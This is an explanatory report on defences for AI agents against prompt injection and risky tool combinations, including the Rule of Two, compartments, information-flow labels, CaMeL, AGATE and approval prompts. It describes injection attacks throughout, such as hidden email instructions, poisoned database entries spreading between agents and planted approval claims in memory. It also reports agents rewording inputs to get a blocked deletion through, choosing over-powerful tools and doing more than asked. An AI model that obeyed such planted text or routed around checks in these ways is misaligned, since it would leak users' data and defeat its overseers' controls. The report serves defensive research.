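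Willison welcomed the Rule of Two because it covers agents that can change state, but he objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" includes any system that matters, so an agent without that property can change things only somewhere like a sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". Under Ayzenberg's reading, the rule covers the case Willison raised, but developers have to decide which systems are sensitive. For example, before letting an agent that browses the web edit a public wiki, a developer would have to decide whether the wiki is a sensitive system.

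### One assistant under the rule

Suppose an assistant has email, a calendar, web access and a shell, which runs commands on the user's computer. The email tool has all three properties by itself, so switching off the other tools would not satisfy the rule. The user has to restrict what the tools can do, and there are three ways to do it:

- Without untrusted input, the assistant reads messages and calendar entries only from approved people, stays off the open web and uses the shell only on the user's own code.
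- Without private data, it works in a sandbox with the web and a shell, but has no access to the user's mailbox, calendar or files.
- Without outward action, it can read everything but cannot send messages, change files, run commands or open web addresses that could carry data out.

| Task | Without untrusted input | Without private data | Without outward action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarise today's mail from strangers | Lost | Lost | Works |
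| Send the team an agenda from the user's calendar | Works | Lost | Draft only |
| Fix and test the user's private code | Works | Lost | Suggestions only |
| Fill in forms on unfamiliar websites | Lost | Works, without the user's details | Lost |
| Try out a program from the internet | Lost | Works in the sandbox | Lost |
| Answer a new customer and book a meeting | Lost | Lost | Draft only |

No version can finish the last task alone, because the task requires a stranger's message, a private calendar and the ability to send. Such requests are ordinary. Meta acknowledges that some highly sought-after uses will not fit the rule, such as background work where asking a person for approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

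Some companies have built one of these versions into their products. For example, OpenAI's Atlas browser, since discontinued, had a "logged out mode" in which the agent could act on websites without the user's credentials.

The rule also depends on how carefully the developer removes a property. Meta suggests that a travel assistant with private data should open only web addresses that come from trusted sources, not ones it has constructed. Anthropic's similar restriction did not stop Paul from getting Claude to spell out a user's name by following links, so a developer would also have to treat links on a stranger's page as untrusted.

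Meta allows an agent to change versions during a session. The assistant could compare hotels on the web, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens the user's calendar. This loss must be permanent because text from the hotel websites is still in the context. Disabling communication prevents a leak, but a hostile page could still lead the assistant to delete appointments, so the user would need to disable changes to the calendar as well.

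Starting a new session clears the context, but not everything the agent has stored. *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications*, by the AI supplier monitoring company PromptArmor, points out that an application's memory and project features can carry sensitive information into later sessions. Files can do the same. If a session with private data saves notes to a folder, and a later session with web access opens that folder, the two sessions together have all three properties.

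Meta says the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. The expense report that revealed a job search involved no hostile text, so an assistant with no access to untrusted input could still have sent it.

### Giving each task only the tools it needs

The assistant needs different tools for a hotel search and a meeting agenda, so its limits could change with the task. The principle of least privilege, a long-standing idea in computer security, is that a program should have only the permissions its work requires. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes applying it to company agents in three layers. The agent receives a permission only if all three allow it:

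1. A ceiling for each department lists every permission its agents may ever have.
2. A classifier, separate from the agent, reads the user's request and predicts which of 15 permissions it needs.
3. A list of forbidden combinations removes permissions that the company does not allow together.

For example, an engineering agent summarising a page in the company's knowledge base can read the knowledge base and do nothing else, although its permission ceiling includes twelve other tools. An attacker who hijacks the agent cannot make it use a permission it doesn't have.

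In Noyan's example of a fictional company, an agent is not allowed to read the database and send external email in the same task. If the classifier predicts that a task will involve both, the third layer removes the email permission. This would prevent some leaks, but it would also stop an agent from emailing customers their own usage figures.

The classifier is the most precise layer, but it is also the easiest to attack because it reads ordinary text. Someone who can influence the task description could cause it to grant more tools. The other two layers limit the damage, since the agent still cannot exceed its ceiling or have a forbidden combination of tools.

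Noyan has not yet tested whether the architecture works, but the paper provides 600 synthetic requests for such a test. Forty-six of them needed a permission outside the department's ceiling. Noyan reduced that number to three by revising both the policy and the requests. A company that writes its ceilings from a policy document will probably block some legitimate work at first. Noyan suggests starting in a mode that only records what the system would have blocked.

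The architecture also assumes that a task does not grow during a conversation. But a user may ask for a summary of a contract and then ask the agent to send it to someone. The system would have to judge the second request with the contract already in the agent's context.

Even a perfect classifier would not always have one right answer, because some tasks have no unique smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports this for 3.2% of Google tasks and 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface to mail, files and other data. For instance, one sufficient set might let the agent read every file, while another lets it read and change the files in one folder. Neither set contains the other, so someone has to choose which risk to accept. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permissions.

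The number of tools an agent has is a poor measure of how limited it is. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) compared coding agents with different sets of tools, including some that could only run code. Their success rates differed by less than three percentage points, although costs changed by 20% to 40%. An agent that can run any code can do most of what the removed tools did, so removing them makes it little safer unless a sandbox also limits what the code can do.

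The agent should not choose its own limits either. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models often picked a more powerful tool when a weaker one was enough, particularly after a temporary failure. The list of permitted tools also has to be stored where the agent cannot edit it. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison describes several attacks in which a coding agent used a permitted file-writing tool to change its own settings and allow more dangerous tools.

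### Checking the installed set at each installation

A user who adds tools over several months may create a dangerous combination without intending to. Wang and colleagues propose a check that runs whenever the user installs a skill. It adds the new skill's capabilities to those of the existing skills and looks for new forbidden combinations. It blocks the installation if any of these is critical, gives a warning if there are only less serious ones, and otherwise allows the skill. It can also list each existing skill that forms a forbidden pair with the new one, along with the evidence.

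The check took less than a millisecond per installation on the 1,520 skills in the study, so speed is not an obstacle. It finds every combination on its list if the capability labels are correct, but many labels are wrong. The SkillReact audit also suggests that most of the check's warnings would be false alarms. Users may start to ignore the warnings, and an employer that blocks every flagged pair would prohibit many harmless ones.

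Another weakness is that the check considers only new combinations. Once a user has accepted a warning about reading files and sending data, installing another skill that reads files does not trigger the warning again, though the new skill would still appear in the list of pairs. Coding agents make this worse because their built-in tools usually read files, use the network and start programs. If the check counts those tools, most forbidden combinations already exist, so it will allow nearly every new skill. If it leaves them out, it will miss combinations between a built-in tool and a skill.

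### Running extensions in separate compartments

Users could keep more of their tools if the tools did not share a context. Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, built an agent that runs each app in its own compartment, with its own copy of the model and its own memory. A central program called the hub controls what passes between compartments. Emailing a file from a cloud drive works like this:

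1. The hub receives the user's request, chooses the email app and notes that the drive may need to help.
2. It starts the email app's compartment and passes on the request, with any stored data the user agrees to share.
3. The email compartment asks the hub for help with fetching a file. It cannot contact the drive directly.
4. The hub compares this with its own plan, asks the user for permission and forwards the request to the drive's compartment in a fixed format.
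5. The file comes back the same way, again with the user's permission. The user also has to approve sending the email.

The parts that pass messages are ordinary programs rather than language models, so hostile text cannot persuade them to break the procedure.

Suppose a malicious email contains instructions for the agent to steal documents from the drive. If the tools share a context, the model can call the drive as soon as it has read the email. In IsolateGPT, the email compartment has to send a request to the hub, and the user sees a warning if the hub identifies the request as unexpected.

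Compartments also prevent some accidents. In one test without isolation, an agent gave a travel app details about heart surgery that the user had shared with a medical app. IsolateGPT asked before sharing this data, and the user refused. The user then had to enter the necessary travel details by hand.

Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks with GPT-4 as the model. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% led to a request for the user's permission, and every request carried a warning. They did not report how many users would refuse, so roughly 7.6% could succeed if a user approved every request. In their tests, IsolateGPT completed tasks as accurately as the version without isolation, and about three-quarters of requests took less than 30% longer.

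IsolateGPT is not designed to stop an attack within a single app. A hostile message can still hijack an email app that both reads and sends mail, although the user has to approve anything the app sends.

### What a permitted message can carry

Compartments that exchange nothing would be safer, but they could not work together to attach a file to an email. When compartments do exchange messages, the hub can check a message's format more easily than its meaning. For example, it can confirm that a date field contains a date. But if the format allows free text, a reply can contain instructions, and the receiving compartment's model will read them.

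*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on IsolateGPT using malicious apps. A malicious app's output could disrupt or hijack the execution of a task, and its description could manipulate the hub's planning. IsolateGPT treats descriptions as trusted, on the assumption that someone has reviewed them before publication.

Their alternative, also called ACE, makes a plan from the user's request alone, before the model reads any app's description or output. It then matches the steps to installed apps, checks that the planned data flows are allowed and runs the apps in isolation. An app's output cannot add a step to the plan. ACE stopped every attack in InjecAgent, a standard set of prompt injection tests, as well as the new attacks on IsolateGPT. But some tasks are hard to plan in advance. If a user asks an agent to deal with whatever has arrived in the inbox, the right steps depend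 on text the planner is not allowed to read.

A message can also do harm without containing an instruction. The name of the payroll file, a favourable review or the phrase "appears documented" can pass through even a narrow channel and lead to a harmful action in the next compartment. Removing free text does not stop every leak either, since a compromised app could encode private data in a series of valid dates.

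### Least authority inside a tool

A compartment around a whole tool can be too coarse. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who has an agent copy a settings file into a new project and later publish the project on GitHub. The file contains a private access key, so the agent publishes the key as well. The researchers saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku. A sandbox with no network access would prevent the leak, but it would also stop the agent from publishing the project, and the researchers expect users to switch off such a restriction quickly.

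One proposal is to give each tool only the authority it needs for a particular call. The tool's developer puts a small sandbox around each operation that affects the outside world, such as writing a file. An automatic analysis of the code then lists the tool's effects and checks that the developer has used the sandboxes correctly. When the agent calls the tool, the user's application compares the effects with a policy and sends limits for that call, such as permission to write only in the project folder.

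The analysis would also expose effects that a tool's description leaves out. In the paper's example, a file-writing tool sends usage statistics that its description doesn't mention, and these could reveal something about a confidential project.

This approach allows more useful work than a general ban, but it needs cooperation from tool developers and proof that a remote server is running the code that was analysed. Adam and colleagues have tried a prototype on one real MCP server. They assume a suitable policy already exists. In the GitHub example, the application could limit which files the agent publishes, but something would still have to identify the settings file as private.

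### When approved connectors change

All these limits depend on what the tools could do when someone reviewed them. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* found that 931 of 2,517 connectors (37%) had changed in some way, which could be as minor as a rewritten description. In July 2026, the headline of Antipov's (2026) *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?* ("Think you know what permissions you gave your AI agent?") overstated this finding by reporting that a third of Claude and ChatGPT connectors had changed their permissions within six weeks.

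| Change between mid-May and the end of June 2026 | Number |
| --- | --- |
| New tools in existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Rewritten tool descriptions | 1,127 |
| Tools that changed what input they accept | 664 |
| Connectors that began adding instructions to the model's context | 283 |
| New permission scopes requested | 86 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools for changing data | 21 |

A permission scope is a category of access that a user grants when signing in, such as reading files. Even if each of the 86 new scopes belonged to a different connector, only 3.4% of connectors would have requested wider permissions. The true share is probably lower, because Slack's connector went from one scope to 34 and the connector for Brex, a finance company, gained 16.

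But a connector can become more powerful without a new scope if it adds tools that use access the user has already granted. Google Drive's connector went from 35 tools to 47, and the number that could delete or overwrite data rose from 9 to 16. Dropbox's connector went from 8 tools to 24, and the number that could write data rose from 3 to 10. The 37% is therefore too high as a measure of changed permissions, while the 3.4% leaves out many changes that matter.

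PromptArmor sells monitoring for changes like these, which gives it a reason to make them sound alarming. But its sample seems to include connectors that were added during the study. The two catalogues together grew from 1,442 connectors in early May to 2,468 at the end of June. The newer connectors had less time to change, so the share among established ones could be higher than 37%.

A connector can gain new tools without anyone installing anything, and this can undo an earlier decision about which tools to allow together. Suppose a company lets an assistant read the web and a private calendar because the assistant cannot send anything. If the calendar connector then gains a tool for inviting guests, the assistant has all three properties in the Rule of Two.

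Version pinning prevents this by tying approval to one exact version. The application stores a fingerprint of the approved files or tool definitions and blocks any version with a different fingerprint until someone reviews it. This works well for a skill stored on the user's computer, but a connector usually runs on its supplier's server, so the application can pin only the tool names, descriptions and inputs it receives, not the code behind them.

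Acharya and Gupta recommend cryptographic checks on tool definitions. A digital signature shows who issued a definition and that nobody has altered it since, but a supplier can also sign a new version with broader powers. Two of the threats they list complicate reviews. A server may return to an older version with a known flaw, so the application should reject old versions even if someone once approved them. A server may also add capabilities in small steps. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one could approve every step, so reviewers should compare each new version with the one that first passed review.

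Pinning delays security fixes as well as unwanted changes, and reviews take time. At the average rates in PromptArmor's study, a company with 20 connectors would see about seven of them change in six weeks, with 13 new tools and nine rewritten descriptions. The company could leave new tools switched off by default and start its review with changes that give the agent access to outside text, private data or a way to act. It should then recheck the whole installed set, not just the connector that changed.

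### Who can set each limit

| Who | What they can limit | What they usually cannot see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extension author | The tool's effects and the access it requests | The other tools in the agent |
| Registry | What authors must declare, and which versions it publishes | Which extensions a user combines |
| Agent vendor | Compartments, installation checks and default settings | Code on other companies' servers, and which data a customer considers sensitive |
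| Employer | Approved connectors, and permissions for each role | Tools that staff install privately, and suppliers' unannounced changes |
| User | Which tools to switch on for a task | What the code does, and how the tools might combine |

The application that runs an agent has a list of its installed tools and could check them together. Vendors can therefore do something to protect users who mix tools themselves, although Willison argues that they cannot. They are in the best position to limit tool combinations by default. But the list does not show everything the tools do. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* found that 189 of the 487 connectors in Claude's directory appeared to use a second AI service. A user's data may therefore reach a company that is not on the list.

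An employer knows more than the vendor about its own data and about who may do what. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised, so security teams also have to verify on whose behalf an agent acts. Employers can enforce some of their decisions about access through the vendor's settings. In Claude, for example, administrators can remove a connector, and individual tools have separate permission settings.

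Companies with several agents have to consider what those agents' tools can do together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how different agents' permissions can combine across a company. If one agent reads customer records and passes summaries to another that sends email, the two can leak the records even if each stays within its own limits. If the agents come from different vendors, as they may, only the company using them is likely to know about both.

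## Checking data flow and asking for approval during a run

A check during the run can be more selective than limits set in advance, which block a tool regardless of how the agent would use it. By the time of the check, the program around the model has a record of what the agent has read. It can therefore let the agent email a public timetable but block it from using the same tool to email the payroll. The program can decide by itself or stop and ask a person.

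### Labels for secrecy and trust

Information-flow control is a computer security method that attaches labels to data and blocks an operation when the labels don't fit the destination. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft adapted it to AI agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). In their system, a secrecy label lists the people who may read a piece of data, and a trust label records whether an outsider could have tampered with it.

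Anything the agent derives from several inputs inherits the strictest combination of their labels. If R(x) is the set of people who may read x, then for data derived from x and y:

readers = R(x) ∩ R(y)
trusted only if x and y are both trusted

The program then applies two rules before each call. Under the trust rule, the agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data led to it. Under the secrecy rule, the agent may send data only to people allowed to read it.

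Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise two emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. The manager also received both emails, one from a colleague and the other from an outside supplier. The supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to forward the newest message in the mailbox to an outside address.

If the model obeys the hidden instruction, the call fails both rules, because an untrusted email led to it and the outside address is not allowed to read the newest message. The program doesn't have to recognise the instruction as an attack.

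The legitimate call passes the secrecy rule:

readers of the summary = {user, manager, colleague} ∩ {user, manager, supplier} = {user, manager}

But in the simplest version of the system, the call fails the trust rule because the model requested it after reading the supplier's email, and nobody can tell how much that email influenced the request. The rules therefore stop both the attack and the user's own task. FIDES and CaMeL both try to avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the calls.

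### FIDES hides untrusted text in variables

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, checks every tool result before the model receives it. If a result would make the labels on the model's context stricter, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The summary task then works like this:

1. The model reads the user's request and calls the mail tool.
2. FIDES puts the text of the emails in a variable.
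3. The model asks a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools, to summarise the variable. FIDES stores the summary in another variable.
4. The model requests a call that sends the summary to the manager. FIDES checks the labels and fills in the text.

Only the user's request determined the tool and the recipient, so the call can pass if the policy allows untrusted text in the body of a message. The hidden instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send anything. The instruction could still make that model return a false or empty summary.

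Some tasks require giving the main model information about a variable's contents. For example, a user may ask the agent to create a calendar event if any new email requests a meeting. FIDES can have the quarantined model output yes or no and pass the answer to the main model. The answer carries at most one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction, so a policy may accept it even though it comes from untrusted text. A hostile email could still cause a wrong answer.

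Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, with hostile instructions planted in the data. Of the attacks, 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent and none succeeded against an agent using FIDES with its policy checks on. When the team switched the checks off and the model could open any variable freely, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding text in variables was not enough by itself.

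The checks also prevented legitimate work:

| Setting | Tasks completed by an ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of the losses came from GPT-4o confusing the variables. With o1, a model better at reasoning, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Other losses are harder to avoid because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the trust rule forbids when an outsider could have written the file.

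The figure of zero also depends on accurate labels. The team marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company cannot know in advance where attacks will appear, so it could easily label a dangerous source as trusted.

Microsoft has since released FIDES as part of its toolkit for building agents, in May 2026, according to its post *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). Another Microsoft post, *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents*, applies labels to the GitHub leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated. The user's access token allowed every call, but a secrecy label would let the agent's program block the copying of data from the private repository, which few people may read, into a comment that anyone can read.

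### CaMeL fixes the plan first

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) has the main model write the whole plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. The main model receives only the user's request and trusted information such as tool descriptions, and writes a short Python program for the task.
2. An interpreter runs the program and keeps tool results in variables that the main model never reads.
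3. A quarantined model without tools does any work that requires reading those results, such as summarising.
4. The interpreter tracks which sources each value came from and checks the security policies before each tool call.

If the user asks for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, the program queries the database, has the quarantined model summarise the result, and sends the summary to Julie. A hostile entry in the database cannot add a step that sends an email. If the program contains an "if", the entry may affect which branch runs, but the main model has already written every branch.

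This guarantee covers the agent's choice of actions but not the content, so a hostile entry could still change the summary Julie gets or put private data in a message that was already part of the plan. The policies in step 4 are meant to stop such data leaks.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, measured CaMeL's performance with GPT-4o. They were comparing it with AuthGraph, their own defence, so they had an interest in the result. AgentDyn is a benchmark of more open-ended tasks.

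| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, AgentDojo | Tasks completed, AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded, AgentDyn | Tasks completed, AgentDyn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40% | 79% | 39% | 53% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| AuthGraph | 1% | 76% | 2% | 51% |

CaMeL took 49 seconds per AgentDojo task, about nine times as long as the agent without a defence, and used about seven times as many tokens. It completed no tasks on AgentDyn, probably because a plan written in advance cannot cover tasks whose next step depends on what the agent finds. A company can't judge CaMeL's security from its AgentDyn result, because an agent that never finishes a task is also safe from attack.

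AuthGraph also makes a plan from the user's request, but lets the agent read tool results normally. The plan records which tools the task needs and which tool each important value should come from. For example, a flight code must come from the flight search. If a hostile hotel listing contains a flight code and the agent tries to book that flight, AuthGraph detects that the code came from the wrong source. AuthGraph can extend the plan during the run, but only with tools from a permitted list. Language models make some of its decisions, so it doesn't offer the same guarantee as CaMeL.

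CaMeL reduces task completion less with newer models, which are better at writing a program for data they haven't seen. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which several agents share professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average drop was 13.4 points. The team had switched on no data-flow policies and had added a full description of every tool's output, so a company that needs policies could see a larger drop.

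### Secure agents that are insecure together

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one protected agent calls another. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent used a database agent to look up job applicants and a notification agent to send their details to Julie. CaMeL protected all three agents. A hostile entry in the database contained an instruction to send the same data to an outside address.

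The planning models of the database agent and the coordinator never read the entry. But the coordinator put the summary into its message to the notification agent, and that agent treated the whole message as a trusted request from its user. It then planned the Slack message to Julie and an email to the outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. In any system where agents call one another and at least one tool returns untrusted data, some request will let that data change another agent's plan. The proof assumes that a user's request can lead an agent to pass any tool's result to any other agent or tool it can call. The weakness is another case of the problem McCullough found in 1988 with connecting secure systems.

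Their solution, multi-CaMeL, separates instructions from data whenever one agent calls another. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and passes such output as variables that keep their labels. The team ran 949 attack cases per model on a version of AgentDojo for several agents:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded, average of five models |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12.9% |
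| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

Protecting each agent separately had already stopped almost all of these attacks. The rest all crossed from one agent to another, and attackers who know about this gap would presumably target it. Two older models account for most of the 12.9%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, although the researchers warn that stronger attacks might succeed.

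### AGATE keeps records across operations

A harmful chain can extend over several sessions or agents. In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a gate that sits between an agent's program and its tools and keeps records from one operation to the next. The gate checks who authorised a call and, separately, where the call's data came from, and it makes its decision without using a language model.

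In AGATE, permission for a tool call can come only from the operator's settings or from an approval that the user gives through the agent's application. Each approval covers one exact combination of tool and inputs, so changing the recipient requires a new approval. By default, it expires after 30 minutes or three uses. Text in a document cannot grant permission. In one test, a planted memory file contained a claim that the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely. The operator had not declared the refund tool as allowed, and AGATE denied the call.

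This could prevent some authorisation confusion, where an agent mistakes advice or findings for approval. But if an operator has allowed the refund tool in general, AGATE already treats it as authorised, and the planted file can still lead the agent to use it.

AGATE stores fingerprints of 12-character pieces of the text the agent reads. Before a call sends text across a boundary, AGATE compares that text with the fingerprints. Suppose the agent reads a maintenance guide with instructions to copy a "deployment check" value from a file into a public internet address record, and the value is really the server's access key. AGATE can match the key to the file despite its harmless name.

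Text matching blocks fewer actions than inherited labels do, because reading a hostile page doesn't restrict everything the agent does afterwards. But it misses anything the agent rewords or translates. In a simulated mailbox task, after AGATE denied a request, the agent rewrote the inputs and its call to a permanent-deletion tool went through.

AGATE also denied at least one call in 6 of 11 ordinary file-processing scenarios. Five of the eight denials blocked legitimate reuse of text, two came from confusing similar file names, and one was correct under the configured rule. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many tasks failed because of these denials, or how much AGATE slows an agent down.

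It is also unclear how many attacks AGATE stops. Zhang and colleagues checked 12 business scenarios for calls that matched an expected tool and recipient. They found such calls in all 12 on OpenCode, where AGATE could only record calls, and in 2 on DeepSeek Harness, where it could block them. A match does not mean that an attack succeeded, since one of the two on DeepSeek Harness was a message to the original recipient that carried out the legitimate request. The two platforms are also hard to compare. In those rounds, an instruction carrying the scenario's content reached only the OpenCode agents, so some attacks on DeepSeek Harness may have failed because the agent never received them.

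### When one document restricts everything after it

The main practical problem with inherited labels is their strictness. For example, a strict secrecy rule would have stopped Paul's leak from Claude's memory. Claude chose each link with private data in its context, so every address would have counted as private. But with memory switched on, the same rule would stop Claude from opening any web page.

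Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that reading more data can never remove such a restriction. Their system, APPA, therefore gives the agent other ways to continue after a refusal. A person or a fixed rule can approve one exact call, or a trusted program can remove the sensitive parts of the data. The agent can also read risky material in a branch of the conversation that APPA later discards.

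Suppose a support agent has to read a public bug report and then update an internal database. In APPA, a branch reads the report and returns only a ticket number, a severity from a fixed list and a component name. The main conversation never contains the report's text, so the agent can still use the database. A hostile report could make the branch return the wrong severity, so the company has to decide whether to trust that value.

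APPA completed 87% to 91% of tasks on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 multi-step office scenarios, and no attack succeeded in 600 runs. Without the branches, one model's completion rate fell from 88% to 56.5%. The FIDES agents in the same test completed 36% to 46% of tasks, and 26% to 35% of attacks against them succeeded. But Kravchenko and colleagues configured FIDES themselves and left out several of the rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as exact recipients and the order of steps. The comparison therefore reflects the policies at least as much as the two designs.

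### Policies, hidden effects and permitted harm

Those policies are difficult to write, even for ordinary cases. Costa and colleagues suggest that the sender and recipients of an email could count as its permitted readers. A strict secrecy rule would then prevent a user from having the agent forward a supplier's quotation to a colleague who wasn't on the original email. A company could relax the rule whenever the user's own request names the new recipient, but the rule would then no longer catch the user's mistakes in such requests.

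Tools without labels are another difficulty. APPA lets their results through as "unknown" until the agent attempts a sensitive call, then refuses the call unless a registered rule can determine the label. This lets a company add labels gradually, but its agents will keep having calls refused until it has labeled the tools they use most.

A check can also cover only what passes through it. In an earlier deployment of AGATE's recording system, a tool had an effect about 25 seconds after it finished, and the system recorded no event for that effect. A label doesn't help once the data reaches a connector on a supplier's server, which may pass the data on.

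Some harmful chains satisfy every data-flow rule. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports an attack that split one payment into many small ones. The attack always succeeded when the policy limited only the size of each payment, and never succeeded when the policy also limited the total.

The agent that opened the payroll file to the whole company might also pass these checks. The file's name came from the company's own drive, which most policies would label as trusted, and the user had asked the agent to sort out access. An agent that reads "appears documented" as approval for a payment is also relying on text from a trusted internal tool. To stop these actions, someone has to think of specific rules about file permissions and payments.

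The expense report that revealed a job search is an even harder case, because a label covers a whole piece of text and only one sentence in the report was out of place. If only the user may read the bank statement, the secrecy rule blocks the whole report, including the totals that the manager needs. If the policy treats the user's request as permission to send the report, the manager also receives the private conclusion about the job search.

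### OpenAI's confirmation rule for plugins

Asking the user for approval is an older safeguard than tracking data. In 2023, OpenAI said in its guidance that its store would reject plugins that took actions without first asking the user to confirm. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* describes how Johann Rehberger checked whether OpenAI was applying the rule.

Rehberger collected data on 445 approved plugins and found 51 that used OAuth, a sign-in standard that can let a plugin act in the user's account. Rehberger tested a few of these and found more plugins that a hostile web page could misuse. One was Chat With Code, which could make private repositories public without asking the user. Rehberger concluded that OpenAI did not seem to be enforcing its review.

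The sample was small and not random, so it doesn't show how many plugins broke the rule. But a proper review should have caught a plugin as powerful as Chat With Code, and OpenAI removed it only after publicity about an unwanted GitHub issue. Rehberger had contacted OpenAI about such problems at least four times. Many agent applications now show the approval prompt themselves, so users no longer depend on each plugin's developer to include one.

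### Why approving single calls hides the chain

An approval prompt that always appears can still leave out what the user needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". A hostile note from a vendor leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

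The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent may send files, and the file name is ordinary. Nothing in the approval prompt is false or suspicious. The call is forbidden only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. A user who approved each step separately could have agreed to the whole chain without being asked about the combination.

Approval prompts in current products often contain even less. Most show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

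### Approval fatigue

People who receive many approval prompts tend to stop reading them. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people who used AI agents reported that they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read prompts carefully. The sample, recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, is too small to give a reliable percentage, but the result casts doubt on whether "Always Allow" usually reflects a considered decision.

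*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* also examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompts gave too little information. A few reports had both problems. Some users had switched off prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

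Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that users may keep approving an agent's actions out of fatigue or pressure to deliver work rather than growing trust in the agent. Some participants described agents that stayed within the folder they were allowed to use but did more there than anyone had asked. Asking users to approve access to the folder would not have prevented this.

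This evidence is mostly users' own reports and incidents they chose to describe. A better test would give people different numbers of prompts and measure how many dangerous requests they approve. *Approve What, Exactly?* includes a calculation of this kind, but it assumes a rate at which people tire, and the policy it finds best changes with that rate.

Fewer approval prompts would reduce fatigue, but something else would then have to make the decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that users often have to choose between repeated approval and automated review they cannot inspect. Users can also set permissions in advance, but these may not suit a later task.

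### A prompt that shows the whole flow

Hossain and colleagues designed a prompt that connects the requested call to the steps before it. In the invoice example, it would contain:

- the user's original restriction, word for word
- the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from a separate record and not from the agent's own description
- the combined effect, which is that a file built from raw invoice rows would go to the auditor
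- links to the steps that support this statement, with any missing evidence marked as missing

When the approval prompt appears, the user has to judge whether the effect breaks the restriction. If the agent changes the file or the recipient after the user approves the call, the system has to check again.

To test the design, the team had 80 volunteers each make 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Each person used one of four prompts.

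| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the call | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

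Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. There is only weak evidence that organising the facts helped further. After adjustment, the new prompt reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on connections across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt.

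Even with the best approval prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests in a short session where half of all requests were unsafe. They would probably miss a larger share at work, where unsafe requests are rare and prompts are frequent.

The participants also received accurate statements of the combined effect, which in practice a program has to work out. In a separate test, the team's monitor detected 107 of 120 violations. It caught 86% of the violations that built up over several steps when its records were complete, but only 64% when some of the agent's actions were missing from them. If the monitor misses a problem, a user who relies on the prompt may be more willing to approve the call.

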